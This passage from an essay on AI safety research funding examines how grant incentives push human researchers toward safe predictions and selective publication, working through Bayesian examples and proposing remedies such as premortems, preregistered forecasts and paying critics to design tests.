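If renewed funding depends on successful predictions, researchers have a reason to predict things that will probably happen anyway. Suppose a team can run either of two experiments on a bridging assumption that has a 30% chance of being true. The safe experiment succeeds 95% of the time if the assumption is true and 80% of the time if it is false. The risky experiment succeeds 70% of the time if the assumption is true and 10% of the time if it is false.

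| | Safe experiment | Risky experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 85% | 28% |
| Bridging assumption after a success | 34% | 75% |
| Bridging assumption after a failure | 10% | 13% |

A grantmaker would learn much more from the risky experiment. But a team that expects to lose its grant after a failed prediction has good reason to choose the safe one, even if everyone involved is honest.

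Selective publication weakens evidence in a similar way. If an experiment succeeds 90% of the time when a theory is true and 20% of the time when it is false, a success has a Bayes factor of 4.5. But if a team runs five such experiments independently and publishes only one that succeeded, it will have a success to publish 67% of the time even if the theory is false. For a reader who knows the team works this way, the published success has a Bayes factor of only about 1.5.

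Timaeus has been more open. Hoogland's close-out lists the projects the group dropped or never published, although it appeared more than a year after the funded work ended. He said the group didn't publish its project on telling memorization from real ability because other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas.

Grantmakers also benefit when their grants look successful. Kidd acknowledged this when he helped fund an analysis of the impact of AI safety organizations. He wrote that the success of projects he had supported would probably affect whether he remained a regrantor, and asked the analyst to put the key results in a public database so that others could find discrepancies.

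In its 2026 appeal to donors, Manifund argued that "a few successes can prove the value of our program", and listed Timaeus first. This can be true if a handful of grants do most of the good. But the successes have to be real improvements in safety, and donors also need to know how many grants failed. Manifund publishes a list of all its regrants, so an outsider could count the failures as well as the successes.

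### Paying for the test

The simplest remedy is for applicants to write down in advance what would change their minds. Richardson praised SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, for including a "premortem" in its application, an account of how the project might fail. A premortem for a theory should name an experimental result that would count as failure. In the 2023 proposal, the team could have committed to stop if, in three of five networks, changes in λ were no closer to the formation of known circuits than randomly chosen points in training were.

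Grantmakers could also collect forecasts before a result comes out, improving on Turner's questionnaire for the maze network in two ways. First, the research team should give its own answers to the grantmaker in advance, with a fixed date for publication. Turner's team seems never to have published its answers. Second, outsiders should estimate how likely the result is if the theory is true and if it is false. Kidd has supported forecasting with $250 for a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus and the charity evaluator GiveWell. He thought that rewarding forecasts of charities' impact would help people give better.

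People who reject a theory are better placed than its supporters to find a test it might fail. A grantmaker could pay one of them to design the experiment, and have both sides commit to how they would interpret the results before anyone runs it. For developmental interpretability, the obvious candidate was the critic who thought that skills with several components explained the transformer results. The cost would have been modest, since Hoogland estimated in 2023 that one paper cost about $40,000, less than 3% of the grant Open Philanthropy made in January 2025.

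The researchers should get the same payment whether the prediction succeeds or fails. Suppose the Bayes factor of 5 in the earlier calculation came from a test with a 90% chance of success if the bridging assumption was true and an 18% chance if it was false. A failure would then have cut the probability of the assumption from 30% to 5%, and the chance that the theory helps from 3% to 0.5%. A grantmaker about to spend $1.5 million would want to know about a failure at least as much as about a success.

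Manifund already encourages donors to offer purchase agreements and advance commitments, which pay for a specific outcome. Paying for a confirmed prediction makes the incentive worse, so donors should promise to pay for a completed and published test instead. Commenters on Manifund's valuation of Timaeus suggested that a large funder repay the small funders who backed a project first. This would make early donors quicker to act, but it would also reward them for guessing what Coefficient Giving will support, which has little to do with whether a theory is true.

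These remedies take time, and they wouldn't have made sense for Kidd's $20,000. They could also hold back a young project, which often learns most by changing its plans. But if a prediction fails, a funder who trusts the team, as Gleave did, can fund the same people to work on something other than the theory.
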